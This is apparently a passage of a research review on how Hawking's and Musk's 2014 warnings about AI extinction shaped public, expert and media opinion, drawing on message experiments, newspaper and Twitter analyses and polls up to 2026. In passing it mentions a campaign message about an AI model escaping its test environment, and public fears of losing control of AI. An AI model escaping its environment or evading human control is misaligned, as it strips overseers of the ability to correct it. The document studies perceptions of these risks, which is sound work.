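| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | not asked | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not asked | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | not asked | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most of the other rows show a small rise or little change, whereas they should show a fall if people had only a fixed amount of worry.

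The exception is the −0.42 in the second experiment. After correction, a result this large would turn up by chance about 5.1% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit. On its own it would be fair evidence for distraction, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi flatly deny in their title and discussion that the narratives distract, but the numbers better support the more cautious statement at the end of their results, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

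People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In Witte's terms, extinction by AI scored high on severity and low on susceptibility, a combination that leads people to dismiss a threat. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

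This is limited evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a foundation's budget and a parliamentary committee's hearing time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to chatbots, makes this point about the study and lists funding and regulators' attention among the open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require examining budgets and legislative calendars.

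### Fear, hope and believability

For AI safety itself, it matters more whether people find an alarming text persuasive and believable than whether it distracts from other causes. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment on this from a master's dissertation at Oxford.

Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that advanced AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read nothing.

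The frightening version raised people's estimate of the existential risk the most, followed by the mixed version. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers also found this version less credible than the others, which reduced its effect, but it still shifted their views more than the hopeful version did. This is perhaps the best direct evidence on the trade-off between alarm and credibility that people accuse Musk of getting wrong.

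The results for policy were different. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three groups of readers supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, which helps explain their support and agrees with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding on remedies. The frightening article was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about the subject.

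Johanna urges caution about these results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts might explain the differences. *Effective AI Outreach*, a still smaller pilot, reports a similar basic effect, with short explanations raising concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants. Its author advocates more such outreach.

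These are ratings of an article. Readers who find a frightening article overdone may blame the scientists who work on the problem, or may think no worse of them. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common.

### Which harms get people to act

Raising concern is easier than getting people to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which AI harms would lead Americans to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces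 people to choose, whereas an ordinary survey lets them rate everything highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so their success did not depend on the exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst of the six themes in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

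A ranking like this cannot show whether any of the messages works, because some theme would finish first and another last whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. There was no control group, and participants did not have to sign anything. The result also doesn't show that messages about catastrophe fail in general, since weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic subject too.

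Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of existential risk:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feels unrealistic.
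- **The self-reference effect.** People engage with and remember what they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They took these ideas from research on other subjects and call their application to AI "inferential". The survey measured which messages people preferred, but not their anxiety about death or understanding of growth, so its results don't show which explanation is correct. The explanation based on anxiety about death also fits poorly with the other findings. In focus groups, people kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and messages about children did well. A child's death is also a reminder of mortality, but parents can easily imagine it, so the self-reference effect seems to be the better explanation.

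Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In their paper, they argue for mobilising the public behind AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no motive to make it look unpopular. But in a survey that June, Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the test then supported its strategy.

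People may also be moved by different messages from the ones they say will move them. People told Ganga Shreedhar and her colleagues that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent ones did better when the team tried messages on 350,000 people, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

A British trial from March 2026 is stronger in this respect because it assigned people to messages at random and included a real petition. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults each read about one of several AI harms, then scored their willingness to act on an index. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who agrees with the conclusion, reports the results. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests that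 the index measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed the petition, which called for AI regulation, but this figure doesn't show how many readers of the extinction message signed.

The sponsors' purpose resembles Trippenbach's. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the proposal for the research, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The trial and the American survey differ on jobs, which ranked first in one and well behind the leader in the other, but extinction ranked last in both. The extinction result is more credible because two teams found it using different methods in different countries.

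Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Warnings like Hawking's may therefore have been less likely to prompt action, because they gave readers reasons to be afraid but nobody in particular to be angry with. The finding also suggests why data centres, which affect local water and electricity bills, attract more protesters than superintelligence does.

Messages about tangible subjects can fail too. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about the economic effects of AI and counted signatures on real petitions. They concluded that turning AI into a political issue reduces its potential to mobilise people.

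Campaigners can talk about both everyday harm and catastrophe, and the order may matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked with all of them started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are small and this was not a randomised comparison, so the finding needs further testing. Musk and Hawking used the opposite order. Their most quoted lines were about the end of humanity, and the more familiar problems appeared in the document attached to the open letter.

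### Four texts for AI experts

The public was only one of the audiences in 2014. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran what seems to be the only randomised test of such texts on AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts:

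- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell summarises the fear that AI may pursue goals people did not intend
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an earlier warning that is mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
- a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention existential risk and served as the neutral text.

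The experts became very slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The vivid scenario was no more or less effective than the Wired article. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are too robust for a short text to shift.

The groups were too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. Comparing two groups of 22 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its effect size is at least about 0.85. The average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review had an effect of 0.29. Asking the same questions before and after the reading removes some of the noise, but the study could still easily have missed an effect of ordinary size, including a backlash. The 24 people who dropped out may also have included those whom the texts annoyed most.

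Field also asked how plausible and convincing the texts were, and Russell's did best. This is consistent with AI researchers preferring a calm argument from one of their own to an emotional one from outside, but the excerpts differed in author, content and tone, and any of these could explain the result. Some written comments show the kind of irritation that critics of the 2014 warnings describe. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a few data points.

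In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

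People who had heard little about the subject moved up by 12 percentage points, and those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. Of the ten people who described their exposure as expert level, eight did not move and two moved down, but two people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The study also had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an apocalyptic title.

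"Expert" means something different in each study. Field's participants knew machine learning, but many had never come across basic ideas in AI safety, while the ten at Harvard considered themselves experts on the arguments about AI risk. AI researchers in 2014 were mostly like Field's participants and were new to those arguments. If the Harvard pattern is real, they might have been easier to persuade than their professional confidence suggests, at least by an hour of argument with objections and answers, which a newspaper quotation about demons did not give them.

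### From one text to the headlines of 2014

All these experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already received many. Even the control groups had lived through a decade of warnings, some from Hawking and Musk. A first serious encounter with the idea may have affected most newspaper readers in 2014 more than a fifth headline does now, as the newcomers at Harvard suggest. But the same words may also have sounded much sillier in 2014, when AI could not hold a conversation or write a program.

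None of these experiments varied the speaker while keeping the words the same. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines imitated a newspaper, and Field gave experts the work of a respected colleague but gave nobody the same text under another name. We can therefore only guess whether Hawking's fame made the warning more persuasive, and whether Musk's made it less persuasive among scientists. Any test today would be confounded by the opinions people have since formed of Musk.

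Another gap in this research is the effect of repeated messages. Most of these studies measured people's opinions soon after they had read a text. Changes in opinion can last a little longer. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes participants whose views on AI in government had shifted days after they read expert commentary on its effects. But the warnings of 2014 and 2015 went on for months, and the effect of repeated messages may grow, or people may tire of them.

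A trial of news articles about climate protests suggests that even one ordinary article can make an issue more prominent in readers' minds. The trial, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, compared 2,573 people who had each read one of 100 randomly chosen real articles with 649 who had read none. This design would suit the 2014 headlines because it doesn't depend on a single text chosen by a researcher. Polls taken after a burst of warnings are less informative, since they can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events behind them. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, for instance, followed a week of such warnings in September 2026.

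As with the climate messages, averages reveal little about the few people who mattered most to AI safety in 2014. In Johanna's study, the frightening article raised the share of people who rated the risk as extremely high by 7 percentage points, or roughly 20 people in a group of about 300. Among strangers on the internet this makes little difference, but 20 new researchers or one new donor would have transformed the field. Trippenbach and colleagues admit in a footnote that people already working on AI safety are unusual in this way: "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They don't specify which warnings, and people whom the warnings put off would not be in the field to describe their reaction. An average of strangers' ratings would also miss a handful of influential computer scientists who decided in 2014 that the subject was nonsense.

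## How news and social media covered AI after the warnings

Hawking's and Musk's warnings reached most people through months of news reports and tweets, rather than through a single text as in an experiment. Researchers have since counted and classified many of these reports and tweets. The warnings could have led journalists to write more about AI, to write about it more gloomily, or to name a different danger. The evidence is strongest that people named a different danger, but even that change seems to have faded from the leading American newspapers within a few years.

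### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and later signed the open letter, though he criticised the alarm.

Fast and Horvitz first picked out every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers then read each paragraph, rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet (the computer network in *The Terminator*) and the film *Ex Machina*.

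Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009 because the newspaper was writing more about AI. Articles expressing fear of losing control of AI increased faster than AI coverage as a whole, and their share of that coverage was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

This would fit the idea that Hawking and Musk changed what the coverage discussed but not its overall tone. But a comparison with the 1980s cannot show that the rise began in 2014. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article that names Musk and Hawking, but they also quote one from 2009 about computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI, who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. So the newspaper was already reporting this fear, as a concern of specialists,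 five years before the warnings.

The workers also found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change a whole year's percentage. A paragraph counted as a mention if at least one of its three readers ticked the box. Fast and Horvitz had tested this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, and found that 81% of the labelled paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two votes raised this to 100% but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

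If the 81% also holds for losing control, about 44 of the 231 mentions are mistakes. Those mistakes may be spread unevenly across the years, which could distort the trend. The workers read the paragraphs after Musk's remarks had become famous, so they may have been quicker to see this fear in a paragraph from 2015 than in one from 1988. Film reviews could also have added to the rise, since articles about AI in fiction became more common too, and both *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina* came out in 2014 or 2015.

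Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend went beyond one newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share of posts about losing control of AI followed a curve similar to the one in the New York Times. The rise is therefore less likely to have come only from the newspaper's choice of stories, though Reddit's users were presumably reading much the same news.

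### How much journalists wrote

Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI began to rise sharply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's article in The Independent. They don't know why, but they note that neural networks had just made a comeback and that a front-page story had covered the AAAI panel.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, date the rise much later. They counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015, then steadily more from about 2016 to a peak in 2019. The dates probably differ mainly because Vicsek and colleagues counted only articles with AI as a main subject, while Fast and Horvitz counted any article with at least one relevant paragraph. Journalists seem to have mentioned AI in passing for some years before they wrote many stories about it.

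Neither count suggests that the warnings set off the growth. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites several studies that put the start of a large increase between 2014 and 2016. Any effect of the warnings should appear in those years, but AI itself was also making news. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. One of the studies the paper reviews found that about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018, a surge that Musk's 2014 remark at MIT is unlikely to explain.

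The warnings made news at the time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes the media as "buzzing" with concern because of Musk, Hawking and a book by Bostrom. In May 2015, Krakovna (2015) still found the media focusing "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, in a Future of Life Institute post titled *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*. But few articles had AI as their main subject in those years, so a story could dominate AI coverage without adding much to the total number of articles.

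The warnings might still have had a delayed effect. In the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) compares them to bad publicity for a little-known product, which can increase sales because more people have heard of it. Editors who ran a story about Hawking in 2014 may have been more willing to run one about AlphaGo in 2016. The article counts are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, since AlphaGo would have been worth covering anyway.

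### Whether the tone changed

Most of the studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed describe coverage of AI as positive overall, and some found it became slightly more negative over time. Vicsek and colleagues also looked closely at 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of these articles, and the reverse was true in 37%.

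That result depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the articles and was by far the most favourable of the three papers. In the other two, costs dominated in 50 of 108 articles and benefits in only 37. The New York Times leaned slightly towards costs, by 43% to 38%. Fast and Horvitz had found at least twice as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones in that paper, so its journalists had probably become more critical of AI, although the two teams measured slightly different things.

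Hawking and Musk were responsible for little of this, because the critical articles were mostly about other things. The most common complaint, that AI did not work well enough, appeared in 53% of all the articles. About a quarter discussed power and regulation, and another quarter discussed bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and when it did, the article was usually criticising the idea. This counts against the distraction argument, at least for these newspapers, because seven years after the warnings their journalists wrote far more about bias and surveillance than about extinction.

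Journalists' choice of sources may help explain why celebrity alarm had so little lasting effect on the tone of coverage. Of the 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company and only eight cited an activist. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described. Companies release new products all the time, and each one gives journalists a reason to write a fairly cheerful story.

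### Which danger people named on Twitter

The social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how a danger can come to seem larger or smaller to the public than it is. The process starts with a signal, such as an accident, a scientific study or a public statement. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners pass the signal on and can strengthen or weaken it, for instance by repeating only part of it or adding emotion. People act on the version that reaches them, and their actions have further effects, such as new laws or a loss of trust in an industry. A minor accident can therefore have enormous consequences, while radon, Witte's example of a serious hazard, leaves most people unmoved.

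Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the social amplification framework to tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that Twitter users who connected AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this connection became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Many studies of social amplification start with a disaster, such as the nuclear accident at Fukushima, but Neri and Cozman trace the connection to experts' public statements rather than to anything AI had done.

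The date is useful because the dramatic warnings, the book and the open letter did not all appear in the same quarter. Musk's demon comparison and Hawking's BBC interview came in the fourth quarter of 2014. Hawking's newspaper article and Bostrom's book had come out months earlier without the same effect on Twitter, and the open letter followed just after that quarter. Neri and Cozman's finding is therefore some of the best evidence that the dramatic warnings had a separate effect.

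The separation is not clean, though. "After the fourth quarter" could include January 2015, when journalists reported the letter together with Hawking's earlier warning. A long book may also take several months to reach its readers. Oren Etzioni blamed the book for news coverage of long-term AI risks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Settling the matter would require tracing how individual messages spread between accounts.

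### What experts and other users tweeted

Two versions of a study from Arizona State University appear to show that AI experts' tweets were gloomier than other people's, as one would expect if experts were spreading the alarm. Both versions compared experts with about 33,000 other users who had posted about AI in February 2017.

The first version of *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) took its experts from an IBM list of 30 "AI influencers". The experts were 38% more negative than the other users, but the list included Musk, so some of that negativity may have been his. Only 35% of the experts' tweets received at least one retweet, compared with 63% of the other users' tweets.

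*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), the version from later that year, replaced the 30 influencers with 9,851 people whose Twitter profiles suggested that they worked on AI or studied it. This reversed the earlier result, as experts' tweets now averaged more retweets than other people's (3.3 versus 1.5). Which group's tweets spread further evidently depends on who counts as an expert.

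The experts in the larger group again scored higher than other users for negative emotion (0.60 versus 0.25), but only because they used more emotional language of every kind. They also scored higher for positive emotion (3.25 versus 0.82). The experts were more positive when measured by the ratio of the two, with more than five times as much positive emotion as negative in their tweets, compared with about three times as much in other users' tweets.

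Experts and non-experts also tweeted about different aspects of AI. Among non-experts, 37% of AI tweets were about the effects of automation on the future. The experts' largest topic, at 25%, was the technical side of building AI systems. Extinction was not among either group's six main topics. The closest topic was myths and the rise of AI, which non-experts discussed more than experts did.

These tweets come from a single period, so they cannot show what the warnings changed, but they help put Neri and Cozman's finding in context. By 2017, people on Twitter who thought of AI as a risk may well have thought of extinction first, but most tweets about AI were not about risk. Many of the non-experts were managers, entrepreneurs or developers, so they were not typical members of the public.

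### From the headlines to government documents

Neri and Cozman describe the people who raised the alarm as experts. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, prefers "expanding experts", meaning people with undoubted expertise in one field who make pronouncements about another. Galanos tracked such statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said more bluntly that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge".

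This is truer of Hawking and Musk than of the others who warned about AI. Russell was a specialist, and so were many of the open letter's first signatories. Specialists were missing from newspaper coverage partly because journalists preferred famous names. A computer scientist who followed the subject only in the news could easily have concluded that nobody in the field took the risk seriously.

Galanos also traces the warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to the thesis, 2016 proposals to regulate AI and robots often cited Hawking by name. If so, a physicist's remarks reached lawmakers within two years, which few safety researchers could have managed at the time.

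Being cited does not necessarily change policy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a critical account of extinction warnings, points to American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 that do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. It dates the change to 2023, when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter about existential risk.

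The two accounts are compatible. An official can quote Hawking to show that AI is important and then write rules about privacy and liability. Galanos's thesis describes governments in the early 2020s as treating AI as a narrow technical field that had little to do with recreating human intelligence. So the warnings may have helped put AI on governments' agendas, but for years officials do not seem to have adopted Hawking's and Musk's view of its dangers.

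### The alarm of 2023

Ryazanov and colleagues studied the next large wave of coverage, collecting 5,846 articles published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. In a sentence about a warning, for example, the software marked who was warning and what the warning was about.

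Media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch. Experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage. Journalists associated AI more closely with danger, and the kinds of threat they described changed. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused all of these changes, which would have been hard to prove because new public warnings about AI appeared in the same six months.

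Researchers disagree about how gloomy the new coverage was. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies that found more emphasis on risk than before, but also one that found mostly positive coverage. Headlines from both periods could help settle how this alarm compares with the earlier one, because headlines are often more dramatic than their articles. Quartz's 2015 headline about Gates and "scary" AI is an example. But the available samples start too late to include the earlier period. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) covers headlines from November 2022 to March 2023, and Roe and Perkins's study of 671 British news items covers January to May 2023.

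Vicsek and colleagues counted AI coverage in the three American newspapers and found minimal coverage in the period that included Hawking's and Musk's warnings, then a sharp surge in 2023. Famous people warned of extinction both times, but in 2023 readers could also try the technology for themselves. That access probably did much more than the warnings to make AI a major news subject.

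## What opinion polls show

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of what the public thought of the warnings, but no pollster seems to have asked about AI and human extinction in the same words both before May 2014 and after January 2015. The surviving questions about extinction were all asked once Hawking and Musk were in the news, and older questions are about robots or AI's general effect on society.

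### Polls taken soon after the warnings

YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) appeared on 15 December, thirteen days after Hawking's BBC interview. YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with Hawking that AI could lead to the end of humanity. 27% thought it probably would and 50% thought it probably would not, even though 78% expected scientists to develop full artificial intelligence some day. Hawking had said only that AI *could* end the human race, so some people who answered "probably would not" may have agreed with him.

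Between 30 March and 2 April 2015, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that artificially intelligent machines might one day "pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In total, 44% were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), while 55% were not too worried or not worried at all.

This poll also offers a rough test of whether the news had alarmed people. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing. People who had heard a lot were about as worried (44%) as those who had heard a little (42%) or nothing (47%). Education complicates the comparison, because graduates had heard more about AI and were much less worried (28%) than people with a high-school education or less (54%). The news may therefore have slightly raised worry among people who were otherwise inclined to be calm,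 but a large effect is unlikely.

In Britain, almost half of the people in a Sky News survey of September 2015 feared that robots could wipe out humanity, according to Rugg's *Survey Says*. In a British Science Association poll the following March, 36% saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival and 60% expected it to reduce the number of jobs (Robohub). YouGov conducted that poll and collected over 2,000 responses (Business Insider, *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*). The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure in March doesn't show that alarm faded over the winter. The age pattern also changes with the question. Young Americans were more pessimistic than old ones when YouGov asked for a prediction, but slightly less worried when Monmouth asked about worry.

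### Questions that go back further

Pollsters asked Americans one question in the same words before and after the warnings. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. Monmouth repeated the question in 2015 and in January 2023 (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The share expecting more harm was 39%, then 42%, then 41%. The share expecting more good fell from 20% to 11% and then 9%, mostly because more people answered "equal amounts". In 1987, more Americans already expected harm than good, and the drop in optimism from 20% to 11% could have happened at any time in the 28 years between the first two polls.

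Europe has a better series of polls. The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. The European Commission repeated several of the questions in spring 2024, with 26,415 respondents. The table combines the 2012 and 2014 results in Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) with those in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). The 2017 column is calculated from the changes the Commission reports.

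| Share of Europeans who | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a positive view of robots | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| think robots need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| think robots steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

By 2024 the questions covered AI as well as robots, and the first question was about their use at work, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

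The share of people with a positive view of robots fell by six points between 2012 and the end of 2014. This is weak evidence that Hawking's and Musk's warnings changed opinion, because the warnings came only in the last seven months or so of a period of almost three years. The Eurobarometer's interviewers had also described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks, such as a co-worker on the factory floor or a robot cleaner, rather than the kind of AI Hawking warned about. The positive view also fell among people with first-hand experience of robots, from 88% in 2012 (European Commission, 2012) to 82% in 2014.

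The second row of the table is closer to what the warnings were about. Anyone Musk had persuaded should have agreed that robots need careful management. But 91% already agreed in 2012, and the figure has drifted down since. Agreement was too high to rise much, but it should not have fallen if the warnings were persuasive.

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed the first three surveys, which had 80,396 respondents in 27 countries. They combined three questions into a score from 0 to 9, which fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. The total decline has a small effect size (0.21), though they note that many campaigns designed to change attitudes achieve no more. People's comfort with a robot assisting them at work fell most steeply. It barely changed between 2012 and 2014 (5.09 to 5.00), then dropped to 4.17 by 2017.

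That timing would fit a delayed reaction to the warnings, but over the same period people became slightly more comfortable with a robot performing surgery on them, which is hard to reconcile with a growing fear that machines would kill people. Gnambs and Appel instead suspect news stories about robots taking jobs, though they note that their data cannot establish causes, partly because each survey questioned different people.

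### Concern and salience

People may worry about a danger when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise. In March 2016, for example, 36% of British respondents told the British Science Association that AI threatened humanity's survival. Later that year, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 38%, followed by climate change with 31% and a pandemic with 27% (YouGov). Robots and AI got 5% (YouGov, 2023).

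People given the list have to weigh AI against nuclear war and asteroids, whereas people asked directly can worry about everything at once. The 36% measures concern and the 5% is nearer to salience, so neither is the true level of fear. Salience matters more for whether voters press a government to act. Americans show the same gap. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov). But in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted that August, only 16% included AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

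Rankings like these change in response to events. In early 2022, the share of Britons who chose nuclear war rose by 18 percentage points within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while the shares for every other cause barely changed (YouGov). In 2014, famous people talked about a comparable event involving AI, but none had happened.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) also compared the harmful consequences of AI with other global risks, using a 2018 survey of Americans. An overwhelming majority thought that AI and robots should be carefully managed, yet more people supported developing AI than opposed it. People can evidently want a technology to be handled with care and still want more of it, so agreement with a cautious statement is weak evidence of alarm.

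AI ranks low partly because people consider extinction terrible but unlikely. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters to rate 18 dangers from AI. The voters rated existential dangers much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi found something similar in their headline experiments.

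Asking people for a probability produces stranger results. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes its earlier survey, which asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. If half the population really expected at least a 15% chance of extinction and acted on that belief, AI would be a major issue in elections. Many people probably pick a number that sounds cautious and don't consider it further.

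### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, concern about extinction was far more common in the United States than it had been after the first warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm others. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. "Terrified" is probably too strong a word for this, because people live calmly with many moderate risks.

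These polls followed another round of warnings. Early that September, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some of the concern they recorded may be a short-lived reaction to that month's news.

General concern about AI has been steadier, rising once in 2023 and then staying flat through three more years of warnings. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. About four in ten said it did in 2021 and 2022, and roughly half in 2023 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). The share was 51% in Pew's 2024 survey and 52% in the latest figure given by Roser (2026) in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative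 than positive*. Roser compared five surveys with different wordings, and in all of them negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones.

Pew asked AI experts the same question, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited. The two groups agreed about some dangers, such as people getting inaccurate information from AI, which highly worried 66% of the public and 70% of the experts. They disagreed most about jobs, which worried 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. The public is now much more anxious than most specialists, which looks odd if the warnings of 2014 were meant to spread specialists' fears to everyone else. AI-safety researchers might reply that most of Pew's experts don't work on safety.

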